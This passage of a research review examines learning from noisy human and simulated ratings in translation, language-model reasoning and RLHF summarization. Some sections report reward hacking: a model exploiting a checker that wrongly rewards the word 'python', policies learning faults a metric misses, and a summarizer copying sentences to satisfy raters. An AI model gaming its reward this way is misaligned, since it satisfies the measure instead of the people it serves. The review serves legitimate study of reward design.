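Variance did the most damage overall, although the system still improved a little at five times the human level. Realistic noise removed almost a third of the gain, so the paper's introduction understates the effect when it says that such noise doesn't significantly degrade the results. A five-star scale has one level fewer than the six that caused no loss, but the difference is probably small.

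These simulated raters are also easier to learn from than real people. Rounding a score or raising it to a power never puts a worse translation above a better one, and the random errors cancel out over many ratings. None of the distortions consistently raises the scores of particular kinds of translation, such as long sentences or fluent mistranslations. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their noise depends only on the translation's true score, while real noise probably depends on the sentence too. The Mechanical Turk workers also had a reference to judge against, which someone reading a translated Facebook post does not.

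### References did better on new sentences

More than 95% of the sentences in the rating stage had already appeared, with their references, in the first stage of training. So the gains above mainly show that a learner can use scores to improve its translations of familiar sentences. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the system on sentences it had never seen, and compared training on scores with an extra pass of training on the references for the same sentences. They repeated the comparison with weak systems that had made only one pass over their original training data. All the scores in these tests were undistorted.

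| Starting system | Familiar sentences: gain from references | Familiar sentences: gain from scores | New sentences: gain from references | New sentences: gain from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, fully trained | 0.07 | 2.82 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Chinese, fully trained | 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| German, weak | 2.94 | 7.07 | 3.94 | 1.61 |
| Chinese, weak | 1.11 | 3.60 | 2.31 | 0.92 |

Training on scores always works better than training on references when the sentences are familiar, partly because a fully trained system had little left to learn from references it had already seen. On new sentences, references work better in three cases out of four, and by more than two to one for the weak systems.

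Nguyen and colleagues also measured the gains differently on familiar and new sentences, which affects how the two compare. On familiar sentences they averaged over translations sampled at random from the policy, but on new sentences the system picked its most likely word at every step. A policy that samples its most likely words more often will do better on the first measure even if those words stay the same. Five passes over the scores raised the gains on familiar sentences to 6.73 and 4.56, but few users would rate translations of the same sentence five times.

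### A competition on product descriptions

The 2017 shared task was a harder test, because the systems had to adapt from general text to Amazon product descriptions. The host conference, WMT (2017), announced that scores would combine several quality measures, but the organisers used only sentence-level BLEU. A system translated the descriptions in a fixed order, received one score for each, and could not return to earlier ones.

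The hidden references were noisy, so a faithful translation could get a low score. Editors had rewritten many translations to suit Amazon's style, turning "Brenndauer: mindestens 40 Stunden" (burning time: at least 40 hours) into "40 hour minimum burn time". For about half the data, the organisers used the seller's original English text as the reference and its German translation as the input. One such reference was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine".

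Sokolov and colleagues report each system's total score, and dividing by the number of sentences gives these averages for the neural systems:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on general text only | 0.171 |
| The same system, learning from scores | 0.183 |
| The same system, learning from scores with a baseline | 0.164 |
| University of Maryland's entry, retrained on selected general text | 0.191 |
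| Trained on the hidden references | 0.601 |

Learning from 1.3 million scores closed about 3% of the gap between the first system and the last. That comparison is biased against learning from scores, because the last system was trained on the same references used to grade it, and the learners' averages include their early attempts. The Maryland entry is a fairer comparison. It selected the general text most similar to the product descriptions, trained on the references for that text, and beat the best system that learned from scores. Adding a baseline made learning worse, which is surprising because baselines are meant to reduce variance.

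An older kind of translation system, based on phrase statistics, averaged 0.177 without learning, and all three versions that learned from scores did worse. The scores they learned from contained no simulated human error, so noisy raters can't be the only reason learning from ratings sometimes fails.

### Whether the reward matters

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, raised a more basic doubt about whether the improvement comes from the ratings at all. They trained a German-English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its score on a test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72. If a learner improves regardless of its ratings, we should expect it to tolerate noisy ones.

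A constant reward can change a model because, without a baseline, every update makes the sampled word more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but training samples the same position in the same sentence only a few times. A word with a probability of 95% therefore usually gets only small increases, without the rare, larger decreases that would offset them. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting concentration of probability on a few words the *peakiness effect*. Earlier research on text generation had found that this concentration alone can improve the output.

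Sampling also rarely picks good words that the model ranks low. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 words and word fragments, Choshen and colleagues gave the right word a reward of 2, the ten words the model initially ranked highest a reward of 1, and all other words a reward of 0. The right word became the model's first choice within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, it barely moved even after a million updates, roughly the number they estimate for real training. Their real translation system ranked the reference word fourth or lower in about half of the cases where its first choice differed from the reference.

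Kreutzer's group had used policy gradients for translation for years. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with experiments in two settings. In the first, the system had already trained on TED talks and received scores for its translations of TED talks. In the second, it had trained on different text, mostly news and parliamentary proceedings, and had to adapt to TED talks using only scores.

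| Training | BLEU, familiar domain | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting system | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward on five translations per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| References | not tested | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward concentrated the probabilities more than any other method but produced no gain. Informative rewards gained up to 4.5 BLEU with one translation per sentence and 6.7 with five, compared with 9.0 for training on references. The method with five translations, *minimum risk training*, would be expensive with human raters because every sentence needs five ratings. Exploring more widely and subtracting a baseline also helped move the reference's words up from the lowest ranks.

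The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues tested their translation system in a familiar domain, where there is little to learn from any reward, so a side effect of training can be as large as the intended effect. In a new domain the reward clearly matters. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gains there are far larger than any in the shared task, perhaps because Amazon's references were so loose.

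Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiment in a familiar domain, which makes the learner's tolerance of noise less reassuring. But the gains shrank as the noise grew, so the reward must have contributed something. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used undistorted BLEU throughout, so their results don't show how much noise a learner could stand in a new domain, where ratings would be most useful.

### Random and systematic errors in language models

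The same dispute has arisen over language models that learn mathematics from automatic checks of their answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test, but did little for a Llama model or made it worse. It attributes the improvement to the Qwen model having seen the test problems before.

That explanation can't be complete, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got improvements from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, they took two versions of a model, from before and after a little training on more carefully selected text, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. They suggest that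 training with random rewards brought out an ability the later version already had.

An improvement after training on ratings is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from them. A convincing experiment also needs to train the model on constant or random ratings for comparison, which Nguyen and colleagues did not do.

Some claims that models tolerate wrong rewards also relied on bad data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked supposedly wrong answers that earlier researchers had used as the answer key, and found that at least 16% were right. Training on the answers that really were wrong left a model 8 to 10% less accurate than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding it only for putting its answer in a box. In a set of database queries, human annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by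 5 to 12%.

Smaller amounts of error do less harm. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, making 10% of the answer key wrong reduced performance by 1.5%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that test results stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the answers wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, concludes that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. If a checker randomly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − a − b. A user who taps the wrong thumb 20% of the time, whatever the answer, would preserve 60% of that difference. Models vary in how much random error they can tolerate. One scored 72% on a mathematics test when rewards were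 reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. Another collapsed at 30% noise.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Nguyen and colleagues did not simulate any distortion that gives the learner such a trigger.

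Random errors can also be hard to notice in a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winner and loser in randomly chosen pairwise preferences. The average gap between the reward model's scores for better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong if the model was small, and when 33% were wrong if it was larger. Yet the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that share could miss the problem.

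The Bradley-Terry formula predicts some shrinkage in the gap between reward scores. If everyone prefers one answer but 16% of the labels are wrong, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7, instead of infinity. More worryingly, the reward model relied more on answer length as labeling errors increased.

### Users who are polite about failures

All these simulated raters give a number or a choice. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated users who react in words, which is implicit feedback that a system has to interpret before it can learn from it. Across 127 runs, small language models worked on tasks by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

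Most runs lasted two weeks and took place in a simulated online shop, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 shopping requests a day. Kongsilp scored it from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched 50 other requests. When the judge had access to the true outcomes, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two weeks.

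Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge, from users' reactions alone, which attempts had succeeded. In one experiment, Google's Gemini wrote the reactions, which included thanks, complaints, vague replies and polite ways of giving up. Three of the five runs collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after one night of training, because the judge had mistaken one to three polite give-ups for successes. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. One shopper had asked for loafers and the assistant had bought nothing, but the judge gave its top score to the shopper's parting reply, "thank you so much for trying to help me!"

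The damage compounded because a model trained on attempts that ended without a purchase bought less often the next day, which produced more failures for polite users to thank it for. At least 96% of the attempts that the three collapsed runs learned from were failures. The task also made collapse easy, because nearly all the model had to learn was to complete a purchase. It did so on 19% of the test requests before training, 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, and 4% in runs that had collapsed.

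A new version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for successes, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so these runs got about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge was given the true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp couldn't explain the decline. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible explanation, but runs in an earlier experiment had learned from even fewer examples and kept their gains for two weeks.

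In the shop, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested the judge in a customer-service simulation, where customers could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the assistant had done what they asked. Customers sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it had never made or had made incorrectly. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons were failures.

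After a month of these lessons from reactions, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. The rate still fell to 13% when the judge knew the true outcomes, so false thanks may explain only part of the decline. Perhaps the rate fell in those runs because about three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks. With three runs of each kind, the overall difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the success rate was 35% for runs that learned from true outcomes and 2% for runs that learned from reactions.

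Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among a run's lessons closely predicted its final score. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with a higher share of failures always ended with lower scores. Kongsilp points out that this figure is partly circular, since a collapsed model can only produce failures to learn from. The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used true outcomes.

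The first night gives better evidence, because the runs had not yet diverged. Of the 20 runs in which a judge read the users' reactions, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

A few errors did so much harm here partly because the shopping assistant learned from at most six attempts on its first night. The translation system made one pass over about 165,000 scores, enough for random errors to cancel out. The shopping assistant's judge also made biased errors, the worst of which rewarded giving up. And the assistant mostly copied accepted attempts, without a baseline that would have made below-average ones less likely.

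Kongsilp also had to decide how polite the users would be. When the assistant bought nothing, the simulated shopper gave up politely half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and said nothing otherwise. If the shoppers had been less polite, some of the runs might not have collapsed. In the translation simulations, every translation is assumed to get a rating, and the rating is assumed to be about the translation. Only data from real users can show how often people thank an assistant that failed, how many give ratings, and what those ratings are about.

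## Controlled studies with recruited raters in translation

Researchers choose how much noise to add to simulated ratings. To measure the noise in real ratings, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler recruited university students fluent in German and English, then trained a translation system on the students' judgements.

### Scoring one translation or choosing between two

They translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to TED talks. They then picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed greatly in how closely they matched a reference translation. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen other students saw the pairs and chose the better translation or "no preference". In both tasks, 100 of the pairs came up twice, to test whether students gave the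 same answer both times. The students didn't see the references, because users of a translation service don't have them.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with oneself, average | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between raters, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardizing each rater's scores | 0.28 | not possible |
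| After dropping the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| After dropping the least consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |

All the figures for agreement between raters are well below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The raw figures are nearly the same for scores and pairwise choices. The students who compared pairs agreed with themselves more often than the raters who gave scores, but there were so few people that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

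Raters disagree partly because the question doesn't specify how to weigh different kinds of error. One source text had two sentences, the second saying that most players had kept the habits they learned in a game. The system translated only the first, as "Find out how you would survive." The English was perfect but half the content was missing, and the scores were among the most scattered in the study. An omission like this is easier to notice next to a translation that includes both sentences. But choosing between two translations is hard when they are equally bad in different ways, and the students found choosing only slightly easier than scoring.

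### Standardizing scores and dropping raters

Suppose a harsh rater gives three translations 1, 2 and 3 stars, and a generous rater gives the same three 3, 4 and 5. They agree on which translations are better and by how much, but never give the same translation the same score. *Standardizing* subtracts each rater's average, so both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1. The usual version, the Z-score, also divides by the rater's standard deviation, so that someone who uses the whole scale counts the same as someone who uses only the middle. Kreutzer calls the adjusted scores Z-scores, but the formula in her thesis only subtracts the average. Standardizing can't help when raters choose between two translations, because those choices have no scale to adjust.

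The other two adjustments discard data. Filtering by rater removes students who answered repeated items inconsistently. Filtering by item removes the translations whose ratings varied most, which here left at least 70% of the translations. The item filter raises agreement almost by definition, since it removes the cases where people disagreed. The rater filter provides better evidence because it selects students for agreeing with themselves, and those students also agree more with each other.

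In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence compare the 0.51 for scores with the 0.39 for pairs and conclude that scores are more reliable. This comparison is weak because the two figures come from different cut-offs, which kept half of the students who gave scores and about a third of those who chose between pairs. With the item filter, pairs are slightly more reliable. The overview also attributes the 0.39 to the item filter, but in the original results it came from dropping raters. The original study does undermine the common assumption that people judge pairs much more reliably than single answers.

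### From ratings to translations

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the standardized scores, averaged over raters, and another on the pairwise preferences. They tested both on 1,314 new translations by correlating the predicted rewards with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into its reference. A good reward model should give lower rewards to translations that need more edits, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.22 for the model trained on scores and −0.13 for the model trained on pairs.

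Both correlations are weak. Inconsistent students are not the main reason for the gap between them, since a gap also appeared when a program replaced the students and derived its judgements from sentence-level BLEU (−0.26 for scores and −0.13 for pairs). There were also twice as many scored translations as pairs, and the test may favour scores because it ranks translations of different sentences against each other, while these pairs only compared translations of the same sentence.

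The next step was to adapt the translation system, already trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs, to TED talks. The table shows its BLEU scores on TED talks after training with judgements from a program or from the students.

| Training | Program's judgements | Students' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting system | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Directly on the log of 800 rated translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
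| With the reward model trained on pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| With the reward model trained on scores | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| The same, using only the 8 most consistent raters | not applicable | 28.1 |
| With a new score for every translation the system tries | 32.5 | not tested |

Training on 153,000 TED references instead gave 34.3, a gain of about 7 points.

Replacing the program with students lowered the score by at most 0.1 points. Having judgements of only 800 translations lowered it by more than 4 points, from 32.5 to 28.2. So in this experiment, the number of rated translations mattered far more than the noise in the ratings.

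Dropping the inconsistent raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51 but didn't improve the translations. This is awkward for the argument that reliable ratings are what make learning possible, and Kreutzer concedes that the general relation between the two remains open. Averaging probably explains the result. If a single rating has reliability α, the average of k ratings has a reliability of about

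kα / (1 + (k − 1)α),

a standard result from psychological testing called the Spearman-Brown formula. For scores, this gives 0.86 with all 16 raters and 0.89 with the best eight, so the filter had almost nothing left to fix. For pairs, it gives 0.81 with all 14 raters and 0.76 with the best five, so the filter did slight damage. The correlations of the reward models moved in the same directions, though by amounts small enough to be chance.

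Averaging also required about 16,000 individual scores for the 800 translations. Users of a product rarely give sixteen ratings of the same translation, and a single rating from an anonymous user can't be standardized. The reliability of such ratings would be closer to the raw 0.23, even if users took as much care as these students.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the students' ratings. To keep the reward models from overfitting to so few ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations of general text that a program had scored against references, and drew about four fifths of the training examples from these. They don't report results for a reward model trained only on the added data. The gain probably didn't come from training on just any reward, though, since constant rewards had no effect when Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a similar system to TED talks.

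### Later evidence on scores and pairs

The final difference between scores and pairs was 0.3 BLEU points, measured with one language pair, one kind of text and two separate groups of students. This is too little evidence to conclude which format is better in general.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, removed one of these weaknesses by having the same three professional translators judge each translation in every format. The translators marked errors in a single translation in the first format, marked errors in two translations side by side in the second, and only said which of two translations was better in the third. The table gives alpha for their judgements of which translation was better, or whether the two tied.

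| | Marking errors, one translation | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The professionals agreed about as little as the students had. Their task was harder, because Song and colleagues deliberately compared systems of similar quality. Again, choosing between translations had hardly any advantage over judging them singly, but marking errors with the translations side by side helped, at least for German. When two Chinese-English translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it consistently 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw them together. So part of the noise in single judgements comes from people noticing a mistake in one translation and missing it in the next.

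Unlike the 2018 result, newer evidence favours training on comparisons. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) trained a model to predict translation quality from pairs of translations and compared it with an existing model, built on the same language model, that learned to predict scores. The model trained on pairs agreed with human judges about which of two systems was better 85.8% of the time, against 82.8% for the other model. For individual translations, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. However, Tan and Monz constructed the pairs from scores instead of asking people to choose between translations, and their loss function also used the size of the difference between the two scores. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether to ask people for comparisons.

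### Marking the good or bad words

A person can also mark part of a translation, which takes less work than writing a reference and gives the model more information than a score. In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov proposed having users highlight a correct part of the translation. Training then reinforces the highlighted words and ignores the rest.

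They had no real highlights, so they simulated them by marking the longest run of words each translation shared with a reference. They adapted the German-English system to a different mix of text and the English-Spanish one to eBay's online shopping text.

| Training | BLEU, German to English | BLEU, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting system | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| On the system's own translations, without feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
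| With the best feedback on whole sentences | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| With highlighted chunks | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| On references | 34.3 | 42.6 |

The second row is a control in which the system trained on its own output without feedback. This alone produced nearly half of the improvement in Spanish. Compared with the control, judgements of whole sentences added only 0.6 points, while highlighting added 3.2. Highlighting may have helped more partly because the system can reuse a correct phrase in other sentences. For example, the German word "vorüber" in "Die Krise ist vorüber" (the crisis is over) is rare, and the system trained without feedback produced "The crisis is above all." Raters had highlighted the correct phrase "is over" in a few other sentences, and the system trained on those highlights translated this one correctly. Whole-sentence feedback might have done better with a method that also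 made bad translations less likely, since this one only reinforced good ones.

Highlighting too few words does no harm up to a point. In Spanish, leaving out a quarter of the correct words made no difference to BLEU. Highlighting wrong words is worse. The score fell from 38.8 to 37.2 when a quarter of the highlighted words were wrong, and to 35.6, the same as without feedback, when half were wrong.

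Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, tested a similar idea with people. Ten annotators, mostly translation students, worked on English-German translations of TED talks. They clicked on the wrong words in some sentences and corrected others. Correcting took about five times as long as marking. The researchers compared the share of words each person had marked or changed in a sentence. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting.

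The higher agreement doesn't necessarily make corrections better than markings. Annotators left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking but only 0.3% unchanged when correcting, and many of their changes were unnecessary. They also missed real errors. When one talk mentioned a program called "cadnano", the system wrote "Caboano", and the annotator's correction kept the wrong name. Marking can't show that a word is missing, because there is nothing to click on, or that words are in the wrong order.

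Training on about a thousand sentences of either kind raised the system's score from 23.9 to 24.6 BLEU, so marking achieved the same gain with far less work. Training on randomly marked words gave 24.1. Training on real markings also brought a modest improvement in a small human evaluation, where raters judged 43% of the changed translations better and 36% worse.

Then the researchers turned the markings into a score for the whole sentence by keeping only the number of marked words and discarding their positions. The result was 24.5, almost as good. Petrushkov and colleagues had found a large advantage for highlighted chunks over sentence feedback, but they had 1.5 million Spanish training sentences, and a model may need many more than a thousand before it sees the same marked word often enough to benefit. Their highlights also contained no human error. More recent work with existing human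 error annotations supports training on positions. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) got better translations by training directly on marked errors than by applying DPO to pairs built from the same data.

### Quality metrics as reward models

The 2018 reward model learned from judgements of 800 translations. Later models learn from ratings that WMT, the annual translation conference, has collected over about a decade. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds. In *direct assessment*, mostly non-experts score a translation from 0 to 100, and these ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs. In *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error and its severity. A minor error generally counts 1 point and a major one 5, so lower scores are better. MQM ratings are expensive and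 exist for only a few language pairs.

Google trained its metric MetricX-24 first on ratings from non-experts and then mainly on ratings from professionals. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, found that standardizing scores by rater often helps with non-experts but not with the professionals, who are few and follow the same rubric. They also discarded most of the 2021 and 2022 ratings of translations into English, because these made the metric worse or came from Mechanical Turk, where quality had been declining.

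Metrics trained on ratings of ordinary translations can miss unusual faults. The previous version, MetricX-23, gave a translation a worse score only 58% of the time when part of it was missing, and 38% of the time when the whole text appeared twice. For MetricX-24, both figures are about 99%. Artificial examples of missing text in the training data helped with that fault, but detection of repeated text improved without any artificial examples of it. Such gaps matter more when the metric is used as a reward, because a policy may learn during training to produce the faults that the metric misses.

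Developers now use such metrics to train translation systems. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, built by further training the general-purpose Gemma 3 models. The first stage trains on example translations, some by people and many by Gemini. For each example it translated, Gemini wrote 128 candidates and MetricX-24 selected the best, so the reference translations in this stage also depend partly on human ratings.

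In the second stage, the model produces its own translations and learns from several rewards. MetricX-24 scores each translation without using a reference. AutoMQM, a model trained on professional error markings, marks errors in new translations so that training can penalize those specific words. A third reward favors translations that sound natural, and a fourth covers general abilities. The only reward that uses references is chrF, which measures overlapping characters.

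The largest model's average MetricX score over 55 language pairs improved from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better). This alone is weak evidence, because the model was trained to improve that metric. Its score on COMET, a metric trained on human ratings but not used as a reward, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4. The comparison covers both stages of training, so it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

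Google also had professional translators mark errors in ten language pairs, on different texts. The results for some of them, again with lower scores better, are:

| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27 billion | TranslateGemma, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
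| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

The translators found clear improvements in seven of the ten language pairs. For English to German, the MetricX score improved from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators found no improvement. Japanese to English got worse because TranslateGemma mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds.

Names are a known weak point of automatic metrics. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) put different kinds of error into reference translations and checked whether metrics still scored a translation higher with the clean reference. When the error was a wrong name, MetricX-24 scored the translation higher with the corrupted reference 23% of the time, more often than for any other error tested. TranslateGemma's reward didn't use references, so this is only a hint about what went wrong in Japanese.

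A bigger change since 2018 is that human references are no longer a safe upper limit on translation quality. Kim and colleagues examined professional translators' judgments of human references in the WMT evaluations. In 2022 and 2023, a reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine translation beat the reference in all three. Across nine evaluations from 2022 to 2024, between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one error. A system trained to match such references will learn some of their errors, and metrics like BLEU will give it a lower score when it improves on them.

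Even so, some developers still reward similarity to references. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) describes a system for legal texts that uses only chrF as its quality reward, and *Translation with Thought* (2026) compares BLEU with rating-trained metrics and with combinations of the two. Comparison with a reference can reveal a wrong name or a missing clause that a learned metric misses. Learned metrics are also unreliable on single translations. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues report that, for English to German, MetricX-24 without references agreed with professionals only 53% of the time about which of two translations was better or whether they tied. It was far more accurate at comparing whole systems, because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of sentences, as they can in training.

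## Controlled studies with recruited raters in other tasks

In the 2018 translation study, a large set of references helped far more than the students' ratings did. Many other tasks have no such set. Nobody can write down the joint movements that make a robot do a backflip, and most people who want a workout song can't compose one. Ratings have worked better in these tasks, although raters' habits have sometimes shaped the results as much as their judgement has.

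### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, with the predicted rewards added up over each clip, while training the policy against the latest version of the reward model. They also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, so that one slip on an obvious pair would not have a large effect on the scores.

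The contractors got one or two sentences of instructions and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the simulator's reward. For seven Atari games, raters made 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the game's score. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never finished the first level, perhaps because the clips were too short to follow. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

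The simulator had no reward for a backflip, but a one-legged robot learned to do them repeatedly from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. (The researchers made these comparisons themselves.)

Comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected simulated judgements only at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned from early, unskilled play and had captured only part of the goal.

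Ratings also can't help a policy that never does anything worth choosing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore combined comparisons with human demonstrations, which made it possible to learn games that need a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Translation systems train on references first for the same reason. Robotics has since moved further towards demonstrations. Large robot models from 2025, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn mainly from recordings of people operating robots.

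### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. Raters chose the best of four outputs. Five thousand choices were enough to make the model's story continuations more cheerful or more vivid. Raters then preferred the new continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness.

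The researchers had first asked for scores from 1 to 10. Raters used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model improved, so a 7 late in training didn't mean the same as a 7 early on. The students in the translation study rated a fixed set of outputs, so that study couldn't have revealed this drift.

Training a model to write summaries took far more ratings and produced worse results. The model trained on up to 60,000 rater choices each for Reddit posts and news articles.

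| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the model's summary to the reference | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred it to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| The model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30 | 26 | 29 |
| The same, for a model trained on references | 8 | 19 |

The model had learned to copy sentences while skipping greetings and other preambles. The instructions told raters to penalize false statements but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true and quick to check against the article. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some raters were mainly checking for copying, and that collecting ratings continuously during training had made this hard to notice in time. Copying did avoid some errors made by the model trained on references, which often paraphrased badly and mixed up names.

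The 96% shows that the model satisfied its raters, but it is weak evidence of quality because the same pool of raters supplied both the training data and the evaluation. One night, a programming error reversed the reward but left the text fluent. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so by morning the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings.

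### Summaries that beat the references

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. They trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on about 120,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries, which served as the references.

The researchers then collected 64,832 comparisons. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then read the post, chose a summary and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, checked the raters' choices against their own and dismissed the weakest raters. They collected the comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches,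 which left time to find problems.

A reward model learned to predict raters' choices, and the policy trained against it with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on references. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings reached about 70%.

Training on ratings made the summaries longer, which accounted for some of this advantage. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted raters' choices from which models had written the two summaries and the log of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that log to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the 70% fell to about 65%, and length explained roughly a third of the larger model's advantage over a model of the same size trained on references.

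The improvement also carried over to news articles, which the model had never trained on. Its summaries were almost as good as those from a model of the same size trained on reference summaries of news articles, and about half as long.

But the references were easy to beat. Reddit users had written them quickly for other Reddit users, and the news references were no better. Raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference, so the researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because editors had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten of the 20 references contained information that wasn't in the article.

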